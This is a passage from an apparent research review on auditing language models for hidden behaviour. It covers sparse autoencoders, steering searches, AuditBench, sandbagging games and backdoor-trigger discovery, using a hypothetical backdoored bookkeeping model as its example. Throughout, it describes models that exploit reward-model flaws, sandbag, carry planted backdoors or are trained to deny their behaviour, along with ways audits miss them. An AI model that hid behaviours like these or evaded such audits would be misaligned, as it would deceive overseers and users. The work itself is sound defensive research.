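After the game, the researchers tried to find the planted documents with semantic search, which takes less computation. A small separate model turns the query and every document into vectors, and the search ranks the documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. When the query was Team 1's sentence, one of the planted documents ranked 20th. Semantic search doesn't use the audited model, so it can't reveal anything that model learned. Team 1's feature may likewise have responded only to the sentence's subject, AI systems that misbehave.

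SAEs did better when the text didn't mention AI. In one exchange, a user asked what wedding rings are made of, and the reply included gold's atomic number, a habit that reward models favored according to the planted documents. When the researchers added up each feature's activity across the exchange, a feature for reward-model flaws ranked 18th out of about a million. Semantic search usually failed on examples like this. The feature therefore seems to connect the habit to what the model had learned about reward models.

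An auditor may not need an odd reply to start from. A chat model reads a marker token just before it writes each reply. The researchers gave the model 100 ordinary questions and found 83 features active on this token more than 90 percent of the time. Two of the 83 related to reward-model flaws. Tally's auditor could read 83 labels in an afternoon, without suspecting anything in particular. But the researchers thought to check the marker only after seeing one of these features active there.

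The researchers also ranked features by how much steering with each one changed the probability of an odd reply, such as a lasagna recipe with chocolate. The features for reward-model flaws ranked high, but amplifying them often made the odd reply less likely. The ranking worked when they steered strongly and ignored whether the reply became more or less likely. They don't know whether those choices would suit another model.

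The conditions in this game favored SAEs. The dictionaries were trained on the audited model's own activations, using text that included the planted documents. Reward-model flaws were the subject of about one document in 10,000, which is far more common than a concept usually has to be for a million-feature dictionary to include it.

Although fine-tuning examples made up only about 3 percent of the training mixture for the game's SAEs, SAEs trained later without them had better features for the flaws. Many of those examples displayed the odd habits, so this result complicates the advice to train an SAE on text where the hidden behavior occurs. The researchers suspect that chat text causes separate features about the assistant to merge into one.

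### The same objective in an open model

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the objective in Llama 3.3 70B so that researchers outside Anthropic could study it. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains the model to prefer one reply over another. They then used that method to train the model to resist questioning.

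The flaws were harder to elicit from the open copy than from Anthropic's original model. Anthropic found that the original revealed them in 1.2 percent of samples when it wrote the user's messages as well as its own, and in 11.4 percent when it continued a plain text about a misbehaving assistant. Both techniques worked on the open copy before it was trained not to confess the flaws, but almost never afterwards.

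The researchers then used Goodfire's SAE for the original Llama model, which had not been trained on the planted documents. They added up each feature's activity on the marker token before replies and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One was active where the model exploited a flaw, for example by giving a country's population in parentheses, using needless decimals, recommending a movie or encouraging the user to vote. It was also active on the planted documents.

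A borrowed dictionary can therefore contain a useful feature, but an auditor could easily overlook this one. In the original model, it was active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. Such a feature would be expected to respond to population figures and decimals anyway, so its response to movie recommendations and reminders to vote is better evidence that fine-tuning had given it a new role. The researchers knew the objective when they picked this feature out of 20, and they ran no blind game to test whether people who didn't know the objective would pick it too.

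### AuditBench

Four teams are too few to compare tools, and people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic's 2025 follow-up, therefore used language models as auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach in AuditBench, a set of 56 models built on Llama 3.3 70B, with four models for each of 14 hidden behaviors.

The versions differ in how the model learned its behavior and how it learned to deny it. Half of the models learned the behavior from 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated it. The other half trained on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which a model called PRISM-4 had shown the behavior, and were then told that they were PRISM-4. The researchers taught some models to deny the behavior using only examples of denial. For the rest, they used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization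 (KTO), which also penalizes examples of confession.

The auditor was an investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run it could chat with the model and use at most one extra tool, and at the end it submitted 10 guesses. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of the guesses matched the hidden behavior. Each tool was tested in 16 runs per model, or 896 runs in total. This scoring is generous, because a run can succeed with nine wrong guesses, while someone auditing Tally would have to investigate all 10.

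| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with scaffolding | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with scaffolding | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with scaffolding | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | 35.5% |
| Any of those three tools, without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri, with summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues ordinary text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's message. With scaffolding, another language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, runs them all and gives the agent the results. Without scaffolding, the agent had to think of each input itself, and these tools made almost no difference.

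SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The SAE tool used Goodfire's dictionary and labels. It ran the audited model on 50 fixed prompts, mostly general questions about the model's goals and behavior, and took the 50 most active features at each token in layer 50. A language model then removed labels that concerned only syntax and discarded tokens whose remaining labels had no common theme.

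The agent couldn't choose the prompts, so it couldn't see which features were active when the model did something odd. Team 2 in Anthropic's game had relied on that. The dictionary also came from the original Llama model, and the tool didn't compare the features with that model's on the same prompts. The poor result is therefore good evidence about this tool but weaker evidence about SAEs in general.

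How a model was trained affected the agent's success as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models trained on documents and then on denials alone, but in only 22.2 percent on models trained on conversations and with KTO. On those harder models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or change activations raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group, but lowered it by between three and four points on both groups trained with KTO.

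The models trained on documents were given descriptions of their own behavior, which probably made it easier for them to describe. Before any training against confession, they admitted to the behavior on about 51 percent of test prompts, compared with 9 percent for models trained on conversations, according to an earlier account by Sheshadri and colleagues. Scaffolded text completion, which resembles their training, succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on the document-trained models. If Tally's developer had trained it on examples of gloomy forecasts without describing the policy in writing, the conversation-trained models, which were harder to audit, would be the better guide.

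A low score can also come from a badly made model. The researchers found that 11.2 percent of their KTO training pairs rewarded the model for writing a user's message instead of its own reply. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed the test, which required a model to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. An auditor can't reasonably be blamed for missing a behavior that a model rarely shows. The scores in the table come from the Llama models, which all showed their behaviors more strongly than the original Llama did.

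### Clues that the agent missed

One AuditBench model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. When the agent audited the version trained on documents and denials, it found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE tool. The tool returned features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent then compared the model's views on regulating AI with its views on regulating other fields.

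If the tool had made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 1.5 percent of the time. Across 56 models, luck alone could produce roughly one such gap. Luck seems an unlikely explanation here, though, because the features pointed so directly to the right subject. The agent didn't need SAEs to find this behavior. It also succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which describe activations in words, and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion.

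Another model was supposed to write programs that solve a problem, but it sometimes wrote programs that just returned the answers its tests expected. The SAE tool returned features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The connection would be obvious to a person who already knew the hidden behavior, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never gave the model an impossible problem with visible tests.

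Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases when a tool produces good evidence but doesn't help the agent reach the right answer. They measured evidence quality separately, partly by giving a language model both a tool's output and the true behavior, and asking whether the output would lead an auditor to that behavior. Clues are much easier to recognize for a model that has been told the answer. If an SAE tool listed "account number" and "pessimism" for Tally, it would easily pass this test, but an auditor who didn't know the answer might see only two ordinary features of a bookkeeping assistant.

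Agents also underused their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without scaffolding, the agent never tried it. When agents prefilled a response, they often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

A tool can hurt an audit by distracting the agent. Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, gave the agent summaries of 50 conversations, most of them about high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as other agents, and half of the agents that read them used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Steering the model toward honesty also distracted the agent, because it produced false confessions for the agent to investigate. This steering lowered the success rate by 11 points on the easiest models.

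The gap might shrink with a better auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites later work by Karvonen and colleagues in which tools such as activation oracles still gave agents no clear gains. Scaffolding helped Haiku 4.5 a great deal, so how a tool presents its results may matter as much as which model reads them.

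The clearest success in finding a trigger also came from prompting. None of the tools that use activations helped with the model that flatters only Anthropic employees. With scaffolded user sampling, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, presumably because its training data contained so many of them. The agent tried such messages itself, compared the replies with those to employees of other AI companies, and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another. The same technique might make Tally write customer messages that contain account numbers.

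*Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps on narrowly fine-tuned models like these would also help with behaviors that arise naturally.

### Five models, some of them sandbagging

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. One group trained five models, and another had to decide which were sandbagging (concealing a capability during an evaluation) and on which tasks. Unlike the previous two tests, this one required auditors to recognize when a model was not hiding anything.

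Two of the five were password-locked. The group that made them had trained them to imitate a weaker model's output probabilities, not just its answers, so that their mistakes looked like a weaker model's. The other three did not underperform, but the group could give them distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. To win outright, the auditors had to be at least 90 percent confident that each password-locked model was sandbagging and at most 50 percent confident that each benign model was, and support their accusations with clear evidence.

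In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use deception probes, which are directions trained on labeled examples to distinguish deceptive text from honest text. They classified one model correctly, missed a sandbagger and misclassified all three benign models as sandbaggers. The probes had correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tasks, but a benign model's double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors couldn't tell which readings to trust. A single SAE feature for deception could fail in the same way.

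In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. A single correct demonstration of a task restored every sandbagger to full performance, which exposed the one they had missed. But demonstrations sometimes improved the benign models too. The auditors finished with two correct answers out of five, the same score they would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

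After the game, both groups worked together on methods the auditors hadn't used, including SAEs and fuzzing, which adds random noise to a model's activations. Noise should lower an honest model's score, but it may raise a sandbagging model's score by disrupting whatever makes it underperform. Taylor and colleagues report that SAEs and fuzzing both showed promise, but found no strong evidence that the auditors would have won with them.

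The researchers advise caution because by then they knew which models were sandbagging and no longer had a time limit restricting how many methods and settings they could try.

There are 10 ways to choose two models out of five, so a worthless score has a 1 in 10 chance of ranking the two sandbaggers highest. If a researcher tries 10 independent worthless scores, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will do so. A researcher who knows the answer can then pick out that score and report a perfect separation, but an auditor in the game would have had no way to choose it.

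Auditors have done better when the target wasn't concealing anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit process Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an automated agent identified three models that would sabotage the company and did not flag two benign ones. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so the result is reassuring about catching open sabotage but is little evidence that the process would catch a model like Tally.

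### What these tests say about steering

AuditBench's low score for steering doesn't measure how well an unsupervised search like MELBO would do, because AuditBench tested supervised steering toward a general trait. The researchers built both steering vectors from contrasting examples, one from honest and dishonest replies and the other from openings that invite a confession and bland openings. They also chose the steering strengths on 12 models whose secrets the researchers knew.

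The score also doesn't settle how well supervised steering can do. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gave the agent an honesty vector built from different examples and applied in a different way. On AuditBench's document-trained models, the agent found the behavior in about 83 to 91 percent of runs, compared with 42 to 44 percent without steering and 35 to 39 percent with the original honesty tool. Because both changes were made together, it isn't clear which mattered more.

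Fuzzing is closer to unsupervised steering because nobody specifies a target behavior. When Anthropic added noise to the middle layer of its reward-seeking model and asked about its motives, fewer than 1 percent of replies revealed the secret at every noise level. But a random vector has only a small component along any particular direction in a large residual stream, a problem MELBO's optimization was meant to solve. Fuzzing is therefore a useful baseline for a steering search, but its failure doesn't predict that the search would fail.

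In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the auditors could not try such a search because the rules barred them from using gradients. The game would otherwise have been a natural place to try one. A deep causal transcoder had already recovered about a third of the hidden performance in a password-locked mathematics model, and the game's tasks had known answers that could be used to choose the best vector.

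Steering might have had the same problem with benign models as the demonstrations did. A MELBO vector greatly improved the arithmetic of an ordinary Qwen model, which nobody had trained to hide anything. An auditor would have to know how much steering improves a comparable honest model before treating improvement under steering as a sign of sandbagging.

An investigator agent would also have to handle the 512 steered replies that a typical transcoder search produces for a single prompt. Fifty summaries from Petri misled Haiku, so it would probably do no better with ten times as many replies unless another program filtered and grouped them first.

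## Using both methods in one audit

An auditor can use both steering and autoencoders. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, the closest thing to a direct comparison, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested both methods, and hybrids of them, on the same backdoored models. Their auditor already knows the bad output and has to find what triggers it, as if Tally's auditor knew about the gloomy forecasts but not which customers receive them. This is easier than a full audit but a realistic starting point for some behaviors. For instance, a developer might suspect that a model writes insecure code in deployment without knowing which cues set this off.

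The project covered only triggers that are concepts, not fixed strings. Qin suggested in a comment that one way to tell them apart is to check whether variants of the trigger also work. Tally's account numbers count as a concept, since any customer's number works, while the staff code that unlocks contract reading is a fixed string.

### Searching for a trigger with a known output

Let $C(x,y;\delta)$ be the model's loss for response $y$ to prompt $x$ while the auditor adds the vector $\delta$ at the source layer. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the response, so a probability of one in a million gives a loss of 13.8, and a probability of one half gives 0.7. None of the prompts contains the trigger, so the loss for the bad output starts out high, and the auditor looks for whatever would lower it.

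The simplest method, SAE attribution, calculates which features would lower the loss if they were slightly more active:

$$\bar g=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\nabla_{h_t}C(x,y;0),\qquad s_i=d_i\cdot\bar g .$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of the user's message, $\bar g$ is the average gradient over those tokens and over the prompts in $P$, and $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The score $s_i$ estimates how much the loss changes per unit of the feature. If $\bar g=(-0.6,0.1)$, a "fruit" feature with direction $(1,0)$ scores −0.6, so adding a little of it makes the bad output more likely. A "weather" feature with direction $(0,1)$ scores 0.1, so adding a little of it makes the bad output slightly less likely. The method needs one backward pass per prompt and no search.

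Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) had used a similar calculation in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, but their target was a direction instead of a string. They took the direction that makes Gemma-2-2b-it refuse requests, measured it at layer 15, and calculated which features at layer 5 would increase it. One of their prompts asked for a strategy for hugging a person, which the model normally provides. The top feature concerned sexual content, and adding it made the model refuse to write sexually explicit material. Randomly chosen features had less effect on the refusal direction. The researchers wrote their three prompts to be borderline cases for refusal, so the method may do worse on ordinary prompts.

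The other methods extend MELBO. The first keeps its unsupervised objective, a large change at the target layer $L$, but builds the steering vector from dictionary features. If $D$ is the matrix of feature directions and $v$ lists how much of each to add, the vector is $Dv$ and the search solves

$$\max_v\ \sum_{x\in P}\Big(\sum_{t\in T}\lVert h_{L,t}(x,Dv)-h_{L,t}(x,0)\rVert^p\Big)^{1/q}-\lambda_1\lVert v\rVert_1 .$$

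The last term penalizes the total amount of all features, which favors vectors made from only a few. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* lists this kind of sparsity as an idea for future work.

Supervised MELBO drops the feature dictionary and replaces the unsupervised objective with the loss on a known output:

$$\min_\delta\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}C(x_i,y_i;\delta)+\lambda_2\lVert\delta\rVert_2 .$$

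Supervised SAE-MELBO makes both changes:

$$\min_v\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}C(x_i,y_i;Dv)+\lambda_1\lVert v\rVert_1 .$$

All the MELBO methods train several steering vectors, each orthogonal to the earlier ones. They add a vector only at the tokens of the user's message.

### Three toy backdoors

Qin and colleagues planted three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how often each model gave its planted response on 100 ordinary prompts and 100 triggered ones:

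| Trigger | Planted response | Ordinary prompts | Triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 1% | 91% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 1% | 96% |
| Astrology and prophetic-sounding language together | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 0% | 91% |

For the training data, a language model rewrote ordinary requests to include the trigger without using obvious words for it. One rewritten request asked for a web programming interface that assigned user privileges according to "celestial influences". The researchers trained only the second half of each model's layers so that an existing SAE for an earlier layer would still work.

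| Method | Output known? | Fruit | Snow and fruit | Astrology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELBO | No | Unreliable | Not reported | Not reported |
| Unsupervised SAE-MELBO | No | Unreliable | Not reported | Not reported |
| SAE attribution | Yes | Top two features matched | Found in two rounds | Similar features in top five, checked afterwards |
| Supervised MELBO | Yes | Found | Mostly snow; fruit ranked ninth | Not reported |
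| Supervised SAE-MELBO | Yes | Every vector matched | Both in the top three | Found in a blind test |

The two unsupervised methods sometimes produced the planted response, but their vectors didn't work consistently across prompts. Neither the closest features nor the steered replies revealed the trigger. The researchers dropped both methods after they failed on the fruit model, the simplest one. The failure didn't surprise the researchers, because a large change at a later layer may have nothing to do with a backdoor.

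This test had a different goal from the earlier one, in which MELBO brought out messages about cheese and hatred, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The earlier test counted a vector as a success if it produced the planted message on a single prompt. Qin and colleagues also wanted the vector to work on many prompts and reveal the trigger.

Attribution may need two rounds, as the snow-and-fruit model illustrates. On prompts that mentioned neither subject, the top ten features were about snow or unrelated to the trigger. When the researchers switched to prompts about snow, features for fruit appeared. This would happen if the backdoor responded to the product of a snow signal and a fruit signal, because the gradient with respect to fruit would be zero until the prompt mentioned snow. The mechanism can't be an exact product, though, since the snow features appeared without any fruit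 in the prompt. Tally's auditor could similarly rerun attribution on prompts that already contain the first suspicious concept.

For the astrology model, Hua designed and trained the backdoor, and Qin looked for the trigger knowing only the planted response. After adjusting the settings and trying several layers, Qin found a short list of features with supervised SAE-MELBO. Of the eight that the post lists, one concerned astrological signs and another personal connections and divine guidance. The rest had labels such as medical conditions, email and the word "usher". Qin generated sets of prompts combining these subjects in different ways, checked which sets produced the planted response, and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology together with language resembling divination. Hua says it took about ten minutes to get from the labels to a working prompt.

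Three quarters of the labels were misleading, but this did little harm because Qin could test guesses on the unaltered model. Such tests are easy when the output is known, because a program can search thousands of replies for the fixed sentence.

Qin and colleagues call these results weak evidence for two reasons. Training on a fixed response may build a simpler mechanism than a natural behavior would have. The responses also hint at their triggers, so someone who read only the line about pseudoscience might well guess that the trigger is astrology. A fair comparison would give a language model only the response and let it test its guesses.

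The second concern is only partly resolved. The researchers still found the fruit features through attribution when they used only "I won't answer", which doesn't mention fruit. But the commenter StefanHex pointed out that the model had always been trained on the full sentence, so the features might come from the missing words. Hua replied that the closest they had come to testing a response unrelated to its trigger was a model that gave vague advice when the prompt concerned working from home with slow wifi. Qin found that complaints about a stressful job in finance also triggered the vague advice, but did not find the intended trigger. The team mostly discounted this experiment because the model's training had not gone as planned.

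### Bananas and moons

The methods did much worse on two more realistic tasks. For the first, the researchers trained Llama on invented documents about a study that found bananas unsafe for people with peanut allergies. The model then warned people with this allergy about bananas. The task was to work out that a peanut allergy triggers the warning, given that the model sometimes gives it.

Attribution ranked a feature for food safety and dietary restrictions first when the target was "I can't advise you to eat bananas" and the prompts were statements about eating bananas. Other features concerned gluten, thunder and programming syntax, but none concerned peanuts. When the prompts were about dietary restrictions other than nuts, the top features were related to refusal. Supervised SAE-MELBO trained four vectors, none of which had a peanut feature at the top.

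However, Qin and colleagues report that these vectors pushed the model to talk about the danger to people with peanut allergies. An auditor could therefore have learned the trigger from the steered replies, even though the feature labels didn't reveal it. The researchers note that someone could also simply ask the model who should not eat bananas, which would have been easier still.

The second task used the ordinary Llama model, without fine-tuning. The researchers asked it to name two moons, in 14 wordings, and used "Phobos and Deimos" as the target answer. These are the moons of Mars, so the researchers hoped to recover the concept of Mars. Attribution at layers 8, 16 and 24 found one relevant feature, for Martian minerals, in the top ten at layer 16. Others in that top ten were for killing, biblical figures and clothing. Supervised SAE-MELBO found vectors that produced the target answer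 but had no Mars feature in their top ten. A similar attempt to get from "I think, therefore I am" to Descartes also failed.

Qin and colleagues offer two explanations. Realistic mechanisms may be inherently harder to trace back to a trigger, or the methods may not be robust enough. In particular, the model might never have phrased its warning about bananas in the words the researchers chose as the target.

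Another possible reason is that an ordinary sentence has many causes. Almost nothing except the backdoor would make Llama say that snow and fruit are like oil and water, so a search for that sentence has to trigger the backdoor. But a model can advise against bananas because it is refusing a request, discussing a diet or giving a food safety warning. If Tally's auditor used "I expect sales to fall" as the target, attribution would probably return features for debt and recession.

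The auditor could calculate each feature's score in both models and subtract the original model's score from Tally's. If "recession" scores −0.5 in both, the difference is zero. If "account number" scores −0.3 in Tally and zero in the original, the difference is −0.3. This is untested, and it would fail if account numbers had an effect only when some other condition was also present.

The team has stopped working on this problem and encouraged others to continue. Other work on reconstructing triggers uses different methods. For example, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Siva Kumar et al., 2026) presents a scanner for sleeper-agent backdoors.

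### What a search among features gains and loses

The main advantage of building vectors from dictionary features is that the features already have labels, so an auditor doesn't need to decompose a finished vector, which can give badly misleading results. The formulas also allow negative entries in $v$, so a push away from "business growth" can appear as a negative entry for that feature, unlike in an SAE's encoder.

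The restriction may also keep the search away from unnatural directions. Many vectors can produce the same behavior, and Qin and colleagues hoped that combinations of a few features would be closer to what the model uses. But the search can still combine features that never occur together, or add a feature at a strength that no prompt produces.

The search may miss directions that have no feature in the dictionary, whereas the original MELBO search can return any direction in the residual stream.

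In practice the limit comes from the penalty, not from the dictionary alone. Qin and colleagues used an SAE with 32 times as many features as the stream has entries. At a stream width of 4,096, that ratio gives 131,072 features, and some combination of that many can reproduce almost any vector. If a vector of length 1 has its own feature, the penalty for using it is $\lambda_1$. If the vector has no feature and the search must spread it equally over 100 perpendicular ones, each gets a value of 0.1, since $100\times0.1^2=1$. These values sum to 10, so the penalty is $10\lambda_1$.

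An auditor can lower $\lambda_1$ so that the penalty no longer rules out such vectors, but then has 100 labels to interpret. This may help explain why the researchers found the setting particularly sensitive.

A missing feature can't fully explain the failure with Mars, since attribution found a feature for Martian minerals in one of the dictionaries. Qin and colleagues suggest measuring how often an uninterpretable vector has a lower loss than a hand-picked combination of relevant features. If it usually does, the optimizer is working correctly, and the assumption that a trigger corresponds to a few features is wrong.

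### A combined audit of Tally

Attribution needs a known output, and an unsupervised steering search can supply one. An audit could therefore use prompting to find suspicious text, features to choose prompts for steering, steering to find outputs, and attribution to look for what triggers them. The counts in the example below are invented. The auditor has Tally's weights, the original open model and a public SAE, but has never seen an account number or a staff code.

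| Step | Begins with | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting tools | 300 replies | 9 that suggest a loan nobody asked about |
| Features on suspicious text | 65,536 features | 24 features on 4 subjects |
| Unsupervised steering | 512 vectors, 6 prompts | 5 groups of vectors |
| Labels from two sources | 5 groups | 2 groups to test |
| Ordinary prompts | 2 groups | 1 confirmed behavior, 1 unconfirmed |

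Prompting comes first because it takes few resources and did best in AuditBench. Different prompting tools also reveal different behaviors. One set of AuditBench models deferred to users even when the users were wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the agent discovered this in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's summaries and 17 of 64 with chat alone. For models that withheld information from users who might harm animals, the agent discovered the behavior in 37 runs with Petri and 60 with chat.

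Since the summaries distracted the agent, it is probably better to run the tools separately and pool their findings. If the runs succeed independently, one run with each tool would together find the deference about 74 percent of the time and the concern for animals about 97 percent, but the auditor would have twice as many guesses to check.

The auditor uses several prompting tools to collect 300 replies from Tally, and nine recommend a loan without being asked. The original model does this in one of 300 replies. If both models were equally inclined to recommend loans, Tally would produce at least nine of the ten recommendations by chance about 1 percent of the time. The difference could still come from harmless sales training, and none of the replies contains a clue about account numbers. If prompting had revealed the whole behavior, the auditor could have gone straight to the last step.

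**Features.** The auditor runs the nine replies through Tally and the SAE. About 2,400 features are active on at least one of them, and 130 are clearly more active on these replies than on Tally's others. To control for the subject of loans, the auditor also compares the replies with conversations in which the customer asks for a loan. When choosing features for Gaperon's language-switching backdoor, Antoun and colleagues similarly included translation prompts, which would help separate the trigger from ordinary requests to switch languages. After the loan comparison and a check against the original model, 24 features remain. They concern borrowing, shortages of cash, contract terms and urging the reader to act.

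Nine replies are too few to show that any of these features is part of a hidden behavior. But the auditor only needs them to suggest prompts, so an unrelated one only wastes a prompt. Features helped in this way with the AuditBench model that was skeptical of AI regulation. If the public dictionary fits Tally poorly, the auditor could train a small dictionary on the difference between the two models' activations, as in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*.

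**Steering.** The auditor writes six prompts on the four subjects, including a request for a cash-flow forecast and a question about a loan contract. A deep causal transcoder learns 512 vectors, and applying each one to all six prompts produces 3,072 replies. MELBO's vectors produced each planted backdoor at a rate of 1 to 3 percent. At that rate, 5 to 15 of the 512 vectors would show a given behavior of Tally's. The real number could easily be zero, because a pessimistic forecast is much less striking than a planted backdoor. The forecast is easier to notice if the reply also contains an unexpected loan recommendation.

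A language model sorts the replies. It discards 48 vectors that produce broken text and 390 that only reword the normal reply. The other 74 fall into 18 groups of vectors with similar effects. The auditor then applies the usual controls and sets aside 13 groups because the original model reacts the same way or random vectors have the same effect, which leaves five groups.

**Labels.** Each group gets one label from steered replies to new prompts and another from attribution. For attribution, the auditor uses a steered reply as the target output and looks for features that would make the unsteered Tally more likely to write it. Because Tally wrote the reply itself while steered, the target is less likely to contain phrasing the model would never choose. The auditor then subtracts the original model's scores.

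One group has these two labels:

- From steered replies: "expects business to get worse, then recommends borrowing."
- From attribution: "identification numbers", "repeat customers", "overdue invoices" and "bank transfers."

The labels differ but don't conflict, because the first describes an effect and the second lists possible causes. Together they suggest four triggers to try. Both labels start from steered text, so they are not fully independent, and agreement between them can't show that the behavior is real.

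A second group makes Tally read contracts more carefully, and attribution links the group to serial numbers and codes. Two other groups produce sales language that the company openly advertises, and the last works on only one prompt and has unrelated features, so the auditor sets these three aside.

**Ordinary prompts.** The auditor now stops steering and writes 20 pairs of forecast requests for each of the four possible triggers. The requests in a pair are identical except that one includes the trigger. For identification numbers, the auditor makes up account numbers in the style shown on the company's public invoices. Tally's forecast is lower with the account number in 18 of the 20 pairs, and lower with each of the other three triggers in 8 to 12. If the account number made no difference, a result of 18 or more would occur about once in 5,000 tries, which is too rare to be explained by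 having tested four triggers. This confirms on the unaltered model that Tally gives gloomy forecasts and that identification numbers trigger them.

The auditor can't confirm the contract-reading group, because only one exact staff code works and none of the 200 codes the auditor invents matches it. Attribution could suggest that the trigger was a code, but not which one. The vector may still be useful after the audit. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* proposes keeping such vectors and watching for real conversations whose activations resemble them. If an employee later uses the staff code, the match might alert the auditor. Mack, who developed MELBO, has agreed that later work should try to show that this kind of monitoring works.

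### Untested parts and a reverse order

Researchers have tested most parts of this procedure separately but not the whole. AuditBench gave its agent one extra tool at a time, so it can't show whether features and steering would work better together. Two of the connections are also untested on their own, namely using a steered reply as the target for attribution and subtracting the original model's scores.

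An audit can miss a hidden behavior even when each step is fairly reliable. If each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance of keeping the evidence for a real behavior, all five together keep it only $0.8^5$, or 33 percent, of the time. The auditor can reduce this loss by making later steps depend less on earlier ones. For example, two of the six steering prompts could concern payroll and taxes even though no suspicious feature relates to those topics. The auditor could also go straight to testing a striking steered reply with ordinary prompts, even if its labels make no sense.

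The auditor could also steer first and then train a new SAE. An SAE tends to miss features that are rare in its training text, and a steered model can write as much text showing a rare behavior as the auditor needs. Suppose the auditor adds Tally's steered forecasts to the SAE's training text until they make up 1 percent of it, and the "gloomy forecast" feature is active on one in ten of the forecasts' tokens. The feature is then active on at least one token in a thousand overall, which should make the SAE much more likely to learn it.

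The auditor should remove the steering vector before collecting activations, then have the unaltered Tally read the forecasts that its steered version wrote. Otherwise the vector would be present at every steered token, and the SAE could learn it as a feature, giving the auditor no new information. However, a model's activations while reading a gloomy forecast may differ from its activations when it is about to write one.

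The new text also wouldn't contain account numbers, since the steered model wrote it without them. The SAE might therefore learn a feature for the forecasts but miss the trigger. To find the trigger, the auditor would run stored customer conversations through the new dictionary and look at what the conversations that activate the feature have in common. These conversations would also be evidence that the feature is active without steering, which the steered forecasts can't provide.
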